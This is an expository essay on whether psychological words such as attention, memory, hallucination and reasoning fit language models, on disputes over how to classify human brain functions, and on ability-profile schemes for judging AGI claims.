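LaCroix and colleagues suspect that the confusion benefits those who cause it. They use "strategic polysemy" for leaving open which of two related meanings a word has, and coin "glosslighting" for a form of this that is common in AI. In glosslighting, a speaker uses a familiar word to suggest something impressive, but can retreat to a narrow technical definition if someone objects. For example, a company can advertise an "agent" and later explain that this is a program that calls a language model in a loop.

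The charge can hold even if nobody intends to deceive, as long as the misunderstanding is foreseeable and journals, investors and newspapers reward the exciting wording. This makes the accusation easier to support but weaker, since it applies equally to a cynical marketing department and a researcher who uses the only word her colleagues know. The evidence that anyone benefits from the ambiguity is also mostly indirect. LaCroix and colleagues cite a study finding that people who know less about AI are more receptive to it, so a company might well gain from leaving them confused.

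### "Just" a predictor

A plain description of a machine doesn't rule out a psychological one. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, criticise the claim that language models can't think because they are "just next-token predictors". They reply that one could equally call people "just next-child producers", because evolution selected our ancestors for reproducing. A simple objective can produce a complicated system. Developers also train most current models on goals other than prediction, such as giving correct or helpful answers.

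Hussain and colleagues defeat the inference, but they don't show that models think, or claim to. They concede that the setting in which people evolved may have favoured cognition more than a collection of text does. The training objective also still helps explain what models do. For instance, it is probably why GPT-4 counted 30 letters so much better than 29. In Marr's terms, next-token prediction describes a problem the system was trained to solve but doesn't specify the algorithm it uses. Similarly, LaCroix and colleagues are right that a model with an invented reference is only producing a likely sequence, but this is also true when the model gets the reference right, so it can't settle whether any reasoning took place.

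Hussain and colleagues also answer the objection that a model is "just a machine". Defining cognition as human would exclude chimpanzees as well as machines. Animal researchers gained a lot by extending words such as "emotion" beyond people, and Hussain and colleagues see no reason in principle to stop at animals. They ask critics to say exactly which capacity is missing and how to test for it.

### Taking the words literally

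In *3. Literalism (Expanded Somewhat)*, a post about her 2018 book *Pieces of Mind*, Figdor argues that when scientists use psychological words for other living things, they refer to the same capacities as in people. We already accept this for vision. A mantis shrimp has very different eyes from ours, but it really sees. Some claims that use these words may turn out to be false, but they are still meant literally. Figdor currently restricts such words to biology because of the evidence, not as a matter of logic, and says that advances in AI may change this.

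The strongest rival to Figdor's position is what she calls the Technical view in *4. The Technical View, and Summing Up*. On this view, "decide" means less when applied to a fruit fly than to a person, even though a mathematical model of human decision-making also fits the fly's behaviour. Figdor asks for a reason to separate the two meanings that doesn't assume humans are the standard.

Critics doubt that the shared models can support Figdor's conclusion. In *Why I am not a literalist*, Drayson (2020) argues that Figdor relies on controversial interpretations of scientific models, and that even the right interpretation wouldn't show that the words' meanings are changing. *What do plants and bacteria want?* (2020) offers a simpler explanation, that most such uses extend an older sense of the word that may have concerned only behaviour.

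A shared equation isn't enough to show that brains and transformers attend in the same sense. The equation would also have to do a similar job in both systems. Lindsay reports that visual attention is thought to act on circuits in which the activity of a group of neurons scales down each neuron's response. Softmax, which transformers use in attention, also divides each number by a total. But a transformer uses softmax again at the very end, to turn scores into probabilities for the next token, and nobody calls that step attention.

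### What each remedy costs

The most drastic remedy is to ban the words. In the 1970s, the AI researcher Drew McDermott mocked programmers who named parts of their programs "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL". LaCroix and colleagues quote his advice to use a name like "G0034" instead and see whether anyone believes that G0034 implements some part of understanding. All four borrowed words have less extreme substitutes.

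| Borrowed word | Possible substitute | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Context-dependent averaging | Breaks with nearly all the technical literature |
| Memory | Context, weights or saved notes | Very little, and it says which store is meant |
| Hallucination | Invented or false statement | Loses a short word that most people now know |
| Reasoning | Intermediate text | Makes it impossible to ask whether the model reasons |

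The last drawback is the most serious, because a ban would use a rule about words to settle a question that needs evidence. Bans are also hard to enforce. LaCroix and colleagues point out that anyone who now says "language models do not hallucinate" will probably seem to be denying that the models make things up. As a milder policy, Wilson recommends that researchers who talk to journalists use a plainer word where one exists, and otherwise accept the shorthand and explain what the system can't do.

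Scare quotes are easy to write, but they don't show which expectations the reader should drop. A model's "attention" might lack the effort or limited capacity of human attention, or share only its name. The marks also disappear in speech and in headlines, and Wei and colleagues left them out of their own title. LaCroix and colleagues think neither scare quotes nor disclaiming footnotes are enough when authors can foresee that readers will be misled.

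Among engineers, "attention" is unambiguous because a formula defines it, but the word can mislead readers who don't know the formula. Researchers haven't yet agreed on a precise definition of "hallucination". "Reasoning" can be defined too loosely. If it means writing intermediate text, a model reasons more whenever it writes more, whether or not the text helps.

Taking these words literally makes them testable and requires the same standard for people and machines. Someone then has to define what each word requires and provide evidence that the machine meets the definition. "Memory" easily applies to machines if it means storing information and using it later, though a notebook also meets that definition. "Hallucination" does not literally apply to a text-only model, because in people it requires something like perception. "Reasoning" could apply to some models and tasks, if the answers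 depend on steps that actually support them. "Attention" refers to several human abilities, so one would first have to choose among them, and the weighted average it refers to in models is not a good match for any of them.

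## How the functions of the human brain are classified, and why this is disputed

Psychologists don't agree on how many abilities the word "attention" covers, or on where attention ends and memory or perception begins. Anyone comparing a machine with a person therefore needs to describe the person first, and that description is also open to dispute.

Such a description relies on a cognitive ontology, a scheme that classifies mental functions and specifies how they are related. Every theory of the mind assumes one. According to one theory of reading, for example, people recognise some written words as wholes and sound out others. As the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out, anyone who accepts this theory accepts that reading includes two decoding processes.

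Many of the broad categories, such as memory and attention, come from everyday speech. *Language and/or memory* (Piai, Madan and Francken, 2025) cites the historian Kurt Danziger's claim that psychologists invented others, such as "intelligence" and "personality", in the twentieth century, or gave the words radically different meanings.

### One region with many functions

Many researchers hoped that brain imaging would show which categories are right. The most common method, functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of nerve activity. If two functions are really separate, one might expect them to activate separate regions.

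In 2005 the neuroscientists Cathy Price and Karl Friston argued that traditional cognitive functions don't match brain regions one to one. Naming pictures, telling braille patterns apart and deciding whether words rhyme all activate the same regions, although any traditional theory would class them as different kinds of task. Tasks that supposedly use the same function can also activate very different regions.

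The intraparietal sulcus, a groove towards the top and back of the brain, is a typical example of a region involved in several functions. Researchers often study it as a region for spatial attention, but Varoquaux, Schwartz and colleagues (2018), in *Atlases of cognition with large-scale human brain mapping*, note that it is also active during mathematics, cognitive control, social cognition and language. Language also involves many other regions, and their map for it covers several areas on the left side of the brain, including Broca's area near the front, and a patch of the right cerebellum at the back.

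Part of this many-to-many relation is harmless. A tennis forehand combines many simpler operations, so nobody expects it to have its own brain region. But the supposedly simpler operations don't seem to have their own regions either.

This makes it risky to infer a mental function from activity in a region, a step that neuroscientists call reverse inference. *Data Triangulation in Consumer Neuroscience* analyses the problem with Bayes' theorem:

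P(function | activity) = P(activity | function) × P(function) / P(activity)

Suppose that the intraparietal sulcus is active in 80% of experiments that involve arithmetic and in 40% of those that don't, and that one experiment in ten involves arithmetic. Out of 100 experiments, the region is active in 8 with arithmetic and 36 without, so only 8 of the 44 experiments in which it is active, or 18%, involve arithmetic. If the region were active in just 5% of the experiments without arithmetic, that figure would be 64%. The figure also depends on how many experiments involve arithmetic. If half of them did, it would be 67%, even if the region were still active in 40% of the others.

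Researchers still often infer mental activities from brain scans alone. *Cognitive and Neural Correlates of Mathematical Giftedness in Adults and Children* reports that most imaging studies of mathematically gifted people tended to do this, with no supporting evidence from behaviour. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* repeats a similar objection to research on moral judgment. Joshua Greene and colleagues took activity in certain regions as support for their theory that people use two processes, one more emotional than the other. If those regions also serve many other purposes, the scans are a weak test of the theory.

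### Aligning the mind with the brain

Price and Friston concluded that mental categories must ultimately correspond to neural ones. The best reason is that neuroscientists want to explain mental functions by what happens in the brain. If a category groups unrelated processes, there is no single mechanism to find, and results about it won't combine into one explanation.

Visual illusions may be such a category. Researchers sort them into illusions of size, contrast, orientation and texture. But Ozkirli, Herzog and Jastrzębowska (2025), in *Computational complexity as a potential limitation on brain–behaviour mapping*, report that people strongly affected by one illusion are not reliably affected by others, even of the same type. Some studies had found stronger size illusions in people with a smaller primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. The finding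 did not replicate, which Ozkirli and colleagues consider unsurprising if no single process produces all these illusions. The example supports revising categories, although the evidence against this one came mainly from behaviour.

Piai and colleagues use Michael Anderson's division of researchers into conservatives, moderates and radicals, according to how much they think the classification should change. Conservatives expect modest revisions to be enough. Moderates would let brain data decide whether to merge two categories or drop one. Radicals expect few one-to-one matches between existing categories and the brain, and want new categories derived from brain data. Russell Poldrack and colleagues, for example, proposed six non-standard psychological dimensions because they predict patterns of brain activity. Price and Friston are hard to place. Anderson counts them as conservatives, but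 according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, they suggested that psychology may be in the position of alchemy before modern chemistry.

Twenty years after their paper, Piai and colleagues see no consensus on how to classify brain functions, citing language and memory as an example. Maps of the brain regions active in the two overlap somewhat, with a correlation of 0.37. In another study, three people with severe amnesia after damage to the hippocampus, a structure important for memory, also named fewer pictures correctly than ten healthy people did. These findings could suggest that finding a word and recalling an event are closely related, or even the same function. But when Piai and colleagues informally polled researchers at a workshop in 2024, most respondents rejected both shared regions and joint impairment as good criteria for treating language and memory as one domain,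 even though the field relies heavily on both kinds of evidence.

### Databases of mental processes

A single experiment tests only a few functions, so revising the whole scheme requires combining results from many experiments. That is difficult when laboratories use different words for the same thing. For example, some call one brain region "V5" and others call it "MT".

Several groups have therefore built databases with standard terms. The Cognitive Atlas, by Poldrack and colleagues, lists tasks and mental processes and links them to each other. The Cognitive Paradigm Ontology describes experiments by what the subjects saw or heard, how they responded, and what instructions they received.

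Varoquaux and colleagues, including Poldrack, used such terms to map brain functions with data from 30 fMRI studies, covering 837 people and 196 experimental conditions. They gave each condition every label that applied to it, from a list of about twenty such as "faces", "words", "right hand" and "calculation". They linked a region to a label like "faces" only if it responded more to faces than to places, objects and scrambled pictures, and if its activity helped a program detect that the person was looking at faces.

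Each requirement removes a different kind of error. Looking at a place activates much of the visual system, as looking at anything does. Comparing places with other pictures removed most, but not all, of these general responses. Together, the two requirements narrowed the map to a small region that researchers already associated with places.

To check that the program wasn't merely recognising particular experiments, Varoquaux and colleagues repeatedly withheld three studies, trained it on the others, and had it predict the labels for the withheld ones. It almost always assigned the right labels, and did better than two standard techniques and an automated summary of published results. The maps also separated eye movements from calculation, although the two nearly coincide in the intraparietal sulcus. They linked eye movements to regions on both sides of the brain, but calculation mostly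 to the left.

This shows that reverse inference is possible despite a many-to-many relation, because a pattern across the whole brain can identify a function even if no single region does. But predictions were worse for new studies than for new people in familiar studies, so the details of an experiment mattered. "Digits" also didn't produce a meaningful map.

A bigger limitation is that nearly all the labels describe what people saw, heard or did. "Language" was the only one taken from the Cognitive Atlas, because the studies had too little else in common at that level. The results so far support categories such as "faces" much more than the disputed ones, such as "attention" or "memory". The labels also restrict what the map can show. The map linked calculation to an area of the cerebellum that other researchers associate with working memory. Since the list had no label for working memory,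 the map couldn't show whether this area helps with arithmetic itself or with remembering intermediate results.

### Three problems with the brain as judge

*Cognitive ontology and the search for neural mechanisms* (Francken, Slors and Craver, 2022) argues that collecting more data won't be enough to determine which brain functions are distinct, because of three connected problems.

The operationalization problem is how to justify the claim that a task measures a certain capacity. In the stop-signal task, people press a key when they see a face, unless they get a signal to stop. In the Simon task, they may have to press a button on the left in response to something on the right, which slows them down. Psychologists say both tasks measure response inhibition, the ability to hold back an action. But one could also say the Simon task measures how people select a response, and nobody can observe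 response inhibition without using some task.

Researchers look for a brain mechanism shared by the activities in a category. Remembering a list of words and recalling a childhood experience both count as remembering, but they activate partly different regions, which could be a reason to split the category.

This leads to the abstraction problem, which is how to decide when two mechanisms are of the same kind. In an example from Francken and colleagues, lodestones, ceramic magnets and electromagnets all attract iron, but their magnetism arises in different ways. Whether they work by the same mechanism therefore depends on how much detail we include. The same objection about grain affects Putnam's octopus. No two brains are exactly alike, so we always have to leave out some detail, and what we can leave out depends on which capacity we are trying to explain.

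The boundary problem is deciding what belongs to a mechanism and what is only background. For example, an electromagnet needs a power source to work, but it's unclear whether the power source is part of the magnet. In brain imaging, researchers usually subtract the activity they see during rest or a control task. The activity that remains depends on their choice of tasks, which is also the source of the operationalization problem.

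Francken and colleagues call this the "cycle of kinds", but they don't think the circle is vicious, because researchers can return to the start with better tasks. For example, expectations help people see unclear pictures, and two experiments suggested different mechanisms for this. The brain might suppress the signals it expects, leaving only the surprises, or it might sharpen the expected signals. A third experiment, in which sounds told people what pattern to expect, favoured sharpening for now. The science of temperature developed similarly, starting from the feeling of hot and cold before anyone knew what that feeling detected.

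The argument counts against classifying functions by brain evidence alone, but not against using brain evidence alongside other kinds. If two tasks activate different regions and brain damage can impair either one without the other, it would be odd to ignore this. Some researchers would probably reply that they only ever meant brain evidence to be one source among several.

### Testing the methods on a chip

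Nobody knows the correct way to classify the brain's functions, so it is hard to tell whether the usual methods of neuroscience would find it. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried these methods on something people do understand, the MOS 6502 processor, which was used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in an early Atari games console. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip and reconstructed its 3,510 transistors, or tiny switches. Jonas and Kording could therefore simulate it exactly, record every transistor, and remove any of them. They used the start-up of three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours".

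An engineer explains the chip as a hierarchy. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for instance by adding the contents of two small stores called registers. The adding circuit is made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording tested how close standard neuroscience methods come to this explanation.

| Method | What it found | What it missed |
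|---|---|---|
| Analysing the wiring | Several "types" of transistor | The chip has only one physical type |
| Removing one transistor at a time | Some removals stopped one game but not the others | No transistor is specific to a game; they perform simple functions such as adding |
| Relating each transistor's activity to the picture | Some responded strongly to the brightness of the latest pixel | These transistors don't directly control brightness |
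| Averaging activity over an area | Rhythms much like those in brains | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Predicting one area's activity from another's | Some real influences, such as that of the registers on the store that holds results | In one game, the influence in the opposite direction |
| Reducing all activity to a few patterns | The chip's clock, and its switching between reading and writing | How the chip processes instructions |

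The removals are perhaps the best warning about reverse inference. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. For some of the others, removing one stopped only a single game. A researcher could call one of these a "Donkey Kong transistor", and the experiment would seem to support the name.

Jonas and Kording consider the objection that brains differ from chips. Neurons work more slowly than transistors, but far more of them work in parallel, and each has many more inputs. Damage to one neuron also usually matters much less, and brains evolved, whereas a small team of engineers designed the chip. Jonas and Kording argue that most differences should have made the chip easier to understand, because it is small, contains one kind of part, and always does the same thing in the same situation, and because researchers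 can run any experiment on it. They therefore see little reason to expect the methods to work better on brains.

This seems right as a warning about the methods, but it doesn't show that the existing categories of brain function are wrong. The test was also rather unfavourable to the methods, because starting up a video game uses most of the chip's functions at once. Jonas and Kording admit that removing transistors would have taught them more if the chip had repeated a single operation, such as one addition. Psychologists try hard to design tasks that isolate a function in this way, though they rarely succeed completely.

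The size of the parts matters too. In an earlier thought experiment, *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, a neuropsychologist examines a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows and finds that all those with display problems have damaged video cards. Her conclusion is correct and would help with repairs, but it doesn't explain how the card produces a picture.

Ozkirli and colleagues think that some links between brain and behaviour could stay hidden even with unlimited recordings. They imagine an animal that lifts one leg when it sees red and the other when it sees green, using 60 neurons that are each either on or off. These neurons have 2^60 possible patterns, more than the number of seconds since the Big Bang. Researchers could easily find a single neuron that was always on for red and off for green. But if all 60 neurons jointly encoded the colour, as in a good secret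 code, and the pattern changed every time, researchers might never find the rule. The example shows only that such a barrier is possible. Brains have no obvious reason to encrypt their signals, and Ozkirli and colleagues accept that whether we can overcome a particular barrier is an empirical question.

### Environment, history and descent

Some philosophers don't expect mental categories to match brain regions. In *Cognitive Kinds*, the first chapter of his book *Cognitive Ontology*, Khalidi (2023) describes these categories as "nodes in causal networks". On his view, a category is real if its properties are linked by cause and effect, even if no single mechanism underlies them all.

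Khalidi also classifies mental functions partly by environment and history. Suppose two people have equally vivid images of a fire in their childhood home, but one was there and the other grew up hearing the story. Only the first has an episodic memory of the fire, even if their brains look the same in a scanner. Neuroscientists usually classify brain states without considering this kind of history, so Khalidi expects mental and neural categories to differ often, which need not mean that either scheme is mistaken.

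In her review of the book, *Muhammad Ali Khalidi's Cognitive Ontology* (2023), Figdor replies that biologists classify brains by history too, since human brains are primate brains. She thinks many-to-many relations may well exist, but not because neuroscientists and psychologists classify things so differently. She also points out that Khalidi gives no clear rule for which causal networks count as real categories. He includes innateness, for example, partly because he thinks that when an ability needs very little information to develop, this causes it not to need learning. Figdor says both describe the same scale, from little information to a lot, so one can't cause the other.

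In *Cognitive ontology in terms of cognitive homology*, Krickel and Goddu give history a different role. They want to group mental functions the way biologists group a bat's wing, a human arm and a whale's flipper, which are called homologous because they are all versions of one inherited forelimb. On their account, two species have the same capacity if it develops in both through the same mechanism, one that is necessary for the capacity and that evolution has conserved. This mechanism can include learning as well as parts of the brain.

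Krickel and Goddu apply this to human grammar and birdsong. Children need to hear speech and young birds need to hear adult song, and both babble before they get it right. Some neurons involved in song learning also resemble cells in the mammalian cortex. But human grammar can produce an unlimited variety of meaningful sentences, while birdsong is much more limited. They say more research is needed to decide whether the two are versions of one capacity.

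Their approach gives biologists a reason to expect findings to carry over from one species to another, because inherited mechanisms often share details that nobody has looked for yet. It is less useful for comparing capacities that evolved separately, however similar they are in practice.

### Starting from the tasks

*How to build a cognitive ontology* proposes starting with the tasks researchers use and leaving open whether the mind has any natural divisions. Its main example is working memory, which psychologists test in several ways. In a digit span task, people repeat a list of digits, either in the order given (forward) or in reverse (backward). In a typical n-back task, they watch a series of items and respond whenever the current one matches the one a set number of steps earlier, for example two.

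The procedure has five steps.

1. Collect all the tasks that published studies use to test working memory.
2. Group the tasks by several criteria, such as how similar the brain activity is, how similar experts consider the tasks, and how they are related historically.
3. Weight the criteria according to the purpose, and combine the groupings into one.
4. Test whether the result is useful for that purpose.
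5. Name the groups.

A hypothetical classification might put forward digit span under "working memory maintenance", because people only have to hold on to the digits, and backward digit span and n-back under "working memory manipulation", because people also have to rearrange or update what they remember. These categories are more specific than "memory" but broader than a separate capacity for every test.

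A clinician who wants to predict the course of Alzheimer's disease may choose different weights from someone who studies healthy brains, and may get different categories. Critics who believe that the mind has one correct set of divisions will see this as a flaw. The paper argues that nobody can identify those divisions without running into the problems that Francken and colleagues describe. This is a fair reply to anyone who wants to derive the categories from the brain alone, but it doesn't show that every grouping is equally good, since some will predict people's performance on new tasks better than others. The proposal is also untested, and the paper leaves the statistics of weighting and the method of evaluation to future research.

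### A system with no brain and no ancestry

These principles can disagree when applied to a machine. Take the question of whether a language model's context window counts as working memory.

If mental categories have to match human brain regions, it makes little sense to ask whether a model has them, because it has no such regions. We could instead classify a model's functions by its own parts, but the resulting scheme might include nothing like working memory. To compare the two schemes, we would need a description of both mechanisms that leaves out neurons and transistors, and we would again have to decide how abstract that description should be.

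Many tasks in a database such as the Cognitive Atlas can be given as text, which seems to make it easier to use, but its links between tasks and mental processes are based on research with people. For example, an n-back task strains people's working memory. A model with the whole list in its context window may only need to find the right position, so success wouldn't show that it has the limited, constantly updated memory that the task measures in people.

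Under Khalidi's approach, whether a category applies to the model would depend on how the model acquired the ability and what surroundings it operates in. A model has no evolutionary past of its own, but it has a history of training and use. That history might support some categories, though probably not episodic memory, which has no close equivalent in a language model. A test score alone couldn't show whether a category applies, since two systems might have come to answer equally well through different histories.

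Common descent gives the clearest answer. A person and a language model have no common ancestor, so none of their capacities are homologous. The model learned from human writing, but it didn't inherit a developmental mechanism. We could still call the capacities analogous, like the wings of bats and insects. Models adapted from the same trained network do have a common origin, so something like descent might help classify models relative to one another.

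The task-oriented approach is the easiest to extend to machines, because it does not depend on brain anatomy or evolutionary history. Researchers could give people and several language models the same working memory tasks and see whether the tasks fall into the same groups. If people who are good at repeating digits backwards also tend to be good at n-back, but the two abilities are unrelated among models, then "working memory manipulation" would be a useful category for people but a misleading one for models. If the groups matched, the same term could describe both people and models, at least for predicting performance on similar tasks.

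## Ability profiles in place of a single scale

Even if words like "memory" and "reasoning" can describe both people and machines, anyone comparing the two still has to decide what to do with the scores. One option is an ability profile, which gives a separate score for each kind of ability instead of one overall score.

To build a profile, a tester lists the abilities, chooses several tasks for each, gives them to the system, and converts the results to a common scale. Suppose one system scores 50 out of 100 on both memory and reasoning, and another scores 95 on memory and 5 on reasoning. Both average 50, but an archive that needs help finding old documents would probably prefer the second. Readers can also combine the separate scores using their own weights, which they can't do with only a total because they can't recover the separate scores from it.

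A profile still requires some weighting. A score for "memory" combines several tasks, such as remembering facts and remembering events, and someone has to decide how much each should count.

### Ten faculties and a human sample

The Google DeepMind scheme by Burnell and colleagues lists ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions (such as planning and holding back an impulse). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of these.

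A tester then builds the profile in three stages.

1. Give the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty. Each task should isolate one ability as far as possible, and the set should vary in difficulty and format. The tasks should stay private, so that developers can't train on them, and an outside party should check both the tasks and the results.
2. Give the same tasks to a large sample of people, with the same instructions and tools. The sample should be representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education, because many real situations require knowledge that people usually gain at school.
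3. For each faculty, calculate the percentage of people the system outscores.

Burnell and colleagues say that a system below the human median on any faculty has a significant weakness and will probably struggle in some real situations. They expect a system above the median on all ten faculties to do well in many situations. They also want testers to report how uncertain each score is, since a model can give very different answers to the same question on different attempts.

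So far this is a plan. Burnell and colleagues show profiles only of hypothetical systems, and they see large gaps in the existing tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

### Ten domains and one percentage

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) published ability scores in *A Definition of AGI*, which defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and skilled as that of a well-educated adult. Their list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of factor analyses of human test scores. The theory puts a general factor at the top, broad abilities below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), one standard version has 16 broad abilities, and Hendrycks and colleagues left out six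 physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch.

Each of the ten remaining domains is worth 10 points.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out a hidden rule for sorting cards | 0 | 7 |
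| Working memory | Add a number to a short list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address from earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the rotated copy of a shape | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much text as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
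| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The total score more than doubled between the two models, but the storage score stayed at zero. Retrieval didn't improve either, as both models got 4 of the 6 points for producing ideas quickly and none of the 4 for avoiding hallucinations. One example of a hallucination test is a question about Napoleon's key strategy in his South African campaign, where the right answer is that he never fought one.

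These scores are out of date and don't show how GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1 would score. Hendrycks and colleagues list only the same two models on the definition's website, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* was still using the old figures late in 2026.

Anyone could test a system against the definition, because it specifies tasks instead of a fixed set of questions. Testers can use the best questions available at the time, which should keep the definition from going out of date. But two testers can reach different totals for the same system, as Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge.

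*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that taking the ten domains from an existing theory has the advantage that a developer can't test a system first and then declare that only the domains where it did well matter. But the paper notes that the definition doesn't require a system to transfer its abilities to new conditions, and doesn't say whether performing well when prompted is enough.

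### Rating the questions

Both schemes start from a list of abilities and then look for tasks to test them. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), by Zhou, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, concentrates on individual test questions. Language models use rubrics, or written marking guides, to rate how much of each ability a question demands, and the researchers analyse how well different raters agree.

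The ratings give a profile of each benchmark, which can show, for instance, that a supposed reasoning test mostly demands specialist knowledge. Comparing the ratings with a model's right and wrong answers gives a profile of the model. A separate program called an assessor uses a question's demands to predict whether the model will answer it correctly.

Suppose the scales run from 0 to 5, and a question about drug doses demands 4 for medical knowledge and 2 for reasoning. Model A usually succeeds up to a demand of 4.5 for knowledge and 3 for reasoning. Model B's limits are 3 and 4.5. The models have the same average, but A will probably answer correctly and B will probably fail for lack of medical knowledge. METR's time horizon similarly tracks how success falls as tasks take people longer to complete, but it has only one scale of demand.

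Unlike the other two schemes, this one has a built-in check, because its predictions can turn out to be wrong. If a scale for metacognition, for example, doesn't help to predict which new questions a model will get right, researchers have a reason to change or drop it. But a rubric may miss what makes a question hard for a machine. GPT-4 was far better at counting 30 letters than 29, though most people rating the two tasks would rate their demands the same. Unless one of the scales captures how common an answer is in written text, the assessor would predict equal success on both.

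### Three verdicts on one profile

In September 2026, after the release of GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also thought that "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition, test or threshold.

A complete profile of Astra wouldn't have settled the matter, because people would still have to agree on what makes a profile "human-level". The table shows the percentage of adults that an invented system outscores on each of DeepMind's ten faculties.

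| Faculty | Adults outscored |
|---|---|
| Generation | 80% |
| Problem solving | 75% |
| Reasoning | 70% |
| Memory | 65% |
| Attention | 60% |
| Executive functions | 55% |
| Social cognition | 20% |
| Perception | 10% |
| Metacognition | 5% |
| Learning | 2% |

If human level means 50%, the typical adult, there are at least three verdicts.

- The median of the ten scores is 57.5%, so the system is above human level.
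- The average is 44.2%, so it is a little below.
- The minimum is 2%, so it is nowhere near.

The average is also easy to raise without improving the weakest abilities. If each of the six best scores rose by ten points, the average would reach 50.2%, but the system would still be worse at learning than nearly all people.

Burnell and colleagues in effect use the minimum score when they look for systems above the median on all ten faculties. This standard is much stricter than it sounds, because most people would fail it. If people's scores on the ten faculties were unrelated, about one adult in a thousand would be above the median on all ten. Human abilities tend to be correlated, so the true share is higher. If scores followed a bell curve and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, the share would be one adult in eleven.

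Burnell and colleagues say that such a system matches at least half of the human sample. That is true for each faculty separately, but the half consists of different people each time. Under the same assumptions, a system exactly at the median on every faculty would match or outperform only one adult in eleven on all ten.

The strictest pattern, the 99th percentile on all ten faculties, is easier to defend. At most 1% of the sample can beat the system on any given faculty, so at most 10% can beat it on one or more. The system therefore matches or outperforms at least 90% of the sample on all ten.

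Hendrycks and colleagues use the average, which fits badly with their own comparison of a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power. They recognise that a system could score 90% in total with no long-term memory storage, which they describe as a form of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the profile alongside the total. Reynolds (2025) makes a similar objection in *From Checklists to Clusters*. A system that scores 90% on speed and nothing on storage still gets nine points for speed, but it is hard to call it generally intelligent if it can't retain anything new.

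There are compromises between the average and the minimum. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) replaces the ordinary average with generalised means, which have the form

((x₁^p + x₂^p + … + xₙ^p) / n)^(1/p).

The x's are the n scores. When p is 1, the result is the ordinary average. Lower values of p give more influence to the weakest scores, and as p approaches negative infinity, the result approaches the lowest score. The invented system gets 44 when p is 1 and about 11 when p is −1. The scores don't determine which p to use, so whoever combines them must also choose how much a weakness should lower the result.

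The choice of weights can matter just as much. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same human theory as Hendrycks and colleagues, but gives half of the total to sensory and motor ability, on the grounds that the body is central to human thinking. A system with full marks in every cognitive domain but no senses or limbs would score 50%. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind rather than its physical equipment, which is also a reasonable choice.

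### What a human list leaves out

The lists in the first two schemes come from human psychology, where the categories are in dispute, and the two schemes differ. Hendrycks and colleagues give speed a tenth of the score, while Burnell and colleagues measure it separately from their list of faculties because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. Only Burnell and colleagues list metacognition as a faculty of its own.

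A list of human abilities also leaves out things that machines do and people don't. Burnell and colleagues concede this, and mention systems that generate images directly or perceive their surroundings by LiDAR, which measures distance with laser light. They also think their categories won't cover some of the abilities that machines will develop. A system scored on such a list gets no credit for these abilities, though it loses points for any human ability it lacks.

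Burnell and colleagues do include text, although it is an awkward case. People read by sight or, with braille, by touch, whereas a language model receives text as tokens and does not have to recognise shapes. Burnell and colleagues suggest that an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it on a page. This is a sensible rule for comparing results, although it gives the machine a partly different task.

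It is also doubtful whether the faculties are separate in a machine. Burnell and colleagues distinguish learning, which acquires knowledge, from memory, which keeps it, but admit that testers may find them hard to tell apart. Hendrycks and colleagues say their domains also depend on one another. Understanding a film, for instance, takes hearing, vision and working memory. Human faculties are interdependent too, but in a machine one component can substitute for another in ways with no human equivalent.

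Suppose a user mentions an address in the morning and asks for it in the evening. A model with a long context window can find it by looking back through the conversation. Hendrycks and colleagues regard this as working memory compensating for missing long-term storage, which they call a "capability contortion" and expect to fail over days or weeks. Burnell and colleagues consider the distinction between short-term and long-term memory specific to the human brain. They assess only how well a system keeps track of information over time, so they would presumably give the model credit for finding the address. The two groups could therefore agree about everything the system does and still give it very different scores for memory. Testing it again after a month would show whether the method still works, which matters more to most users than how the ability is classified.

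Tools and the choice of harness cause similar problems. If a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures how well it searches. AGI Society reports that on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. The lower score could reflect a weakness in reasoning or in memory, so it isn't obvious where it belongs in a profile.

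Another difficulty is that percentiles depend on who is in the sample. Suppose adults average 60 on a task, with a standard deviation of 10, and a system scores 70. It outscores about 84% of them. If university graduates average 70 with the same spread, the system outscores only half of them. DeepMind's requirement of a secondary education also raises the standard, though presumably by less.

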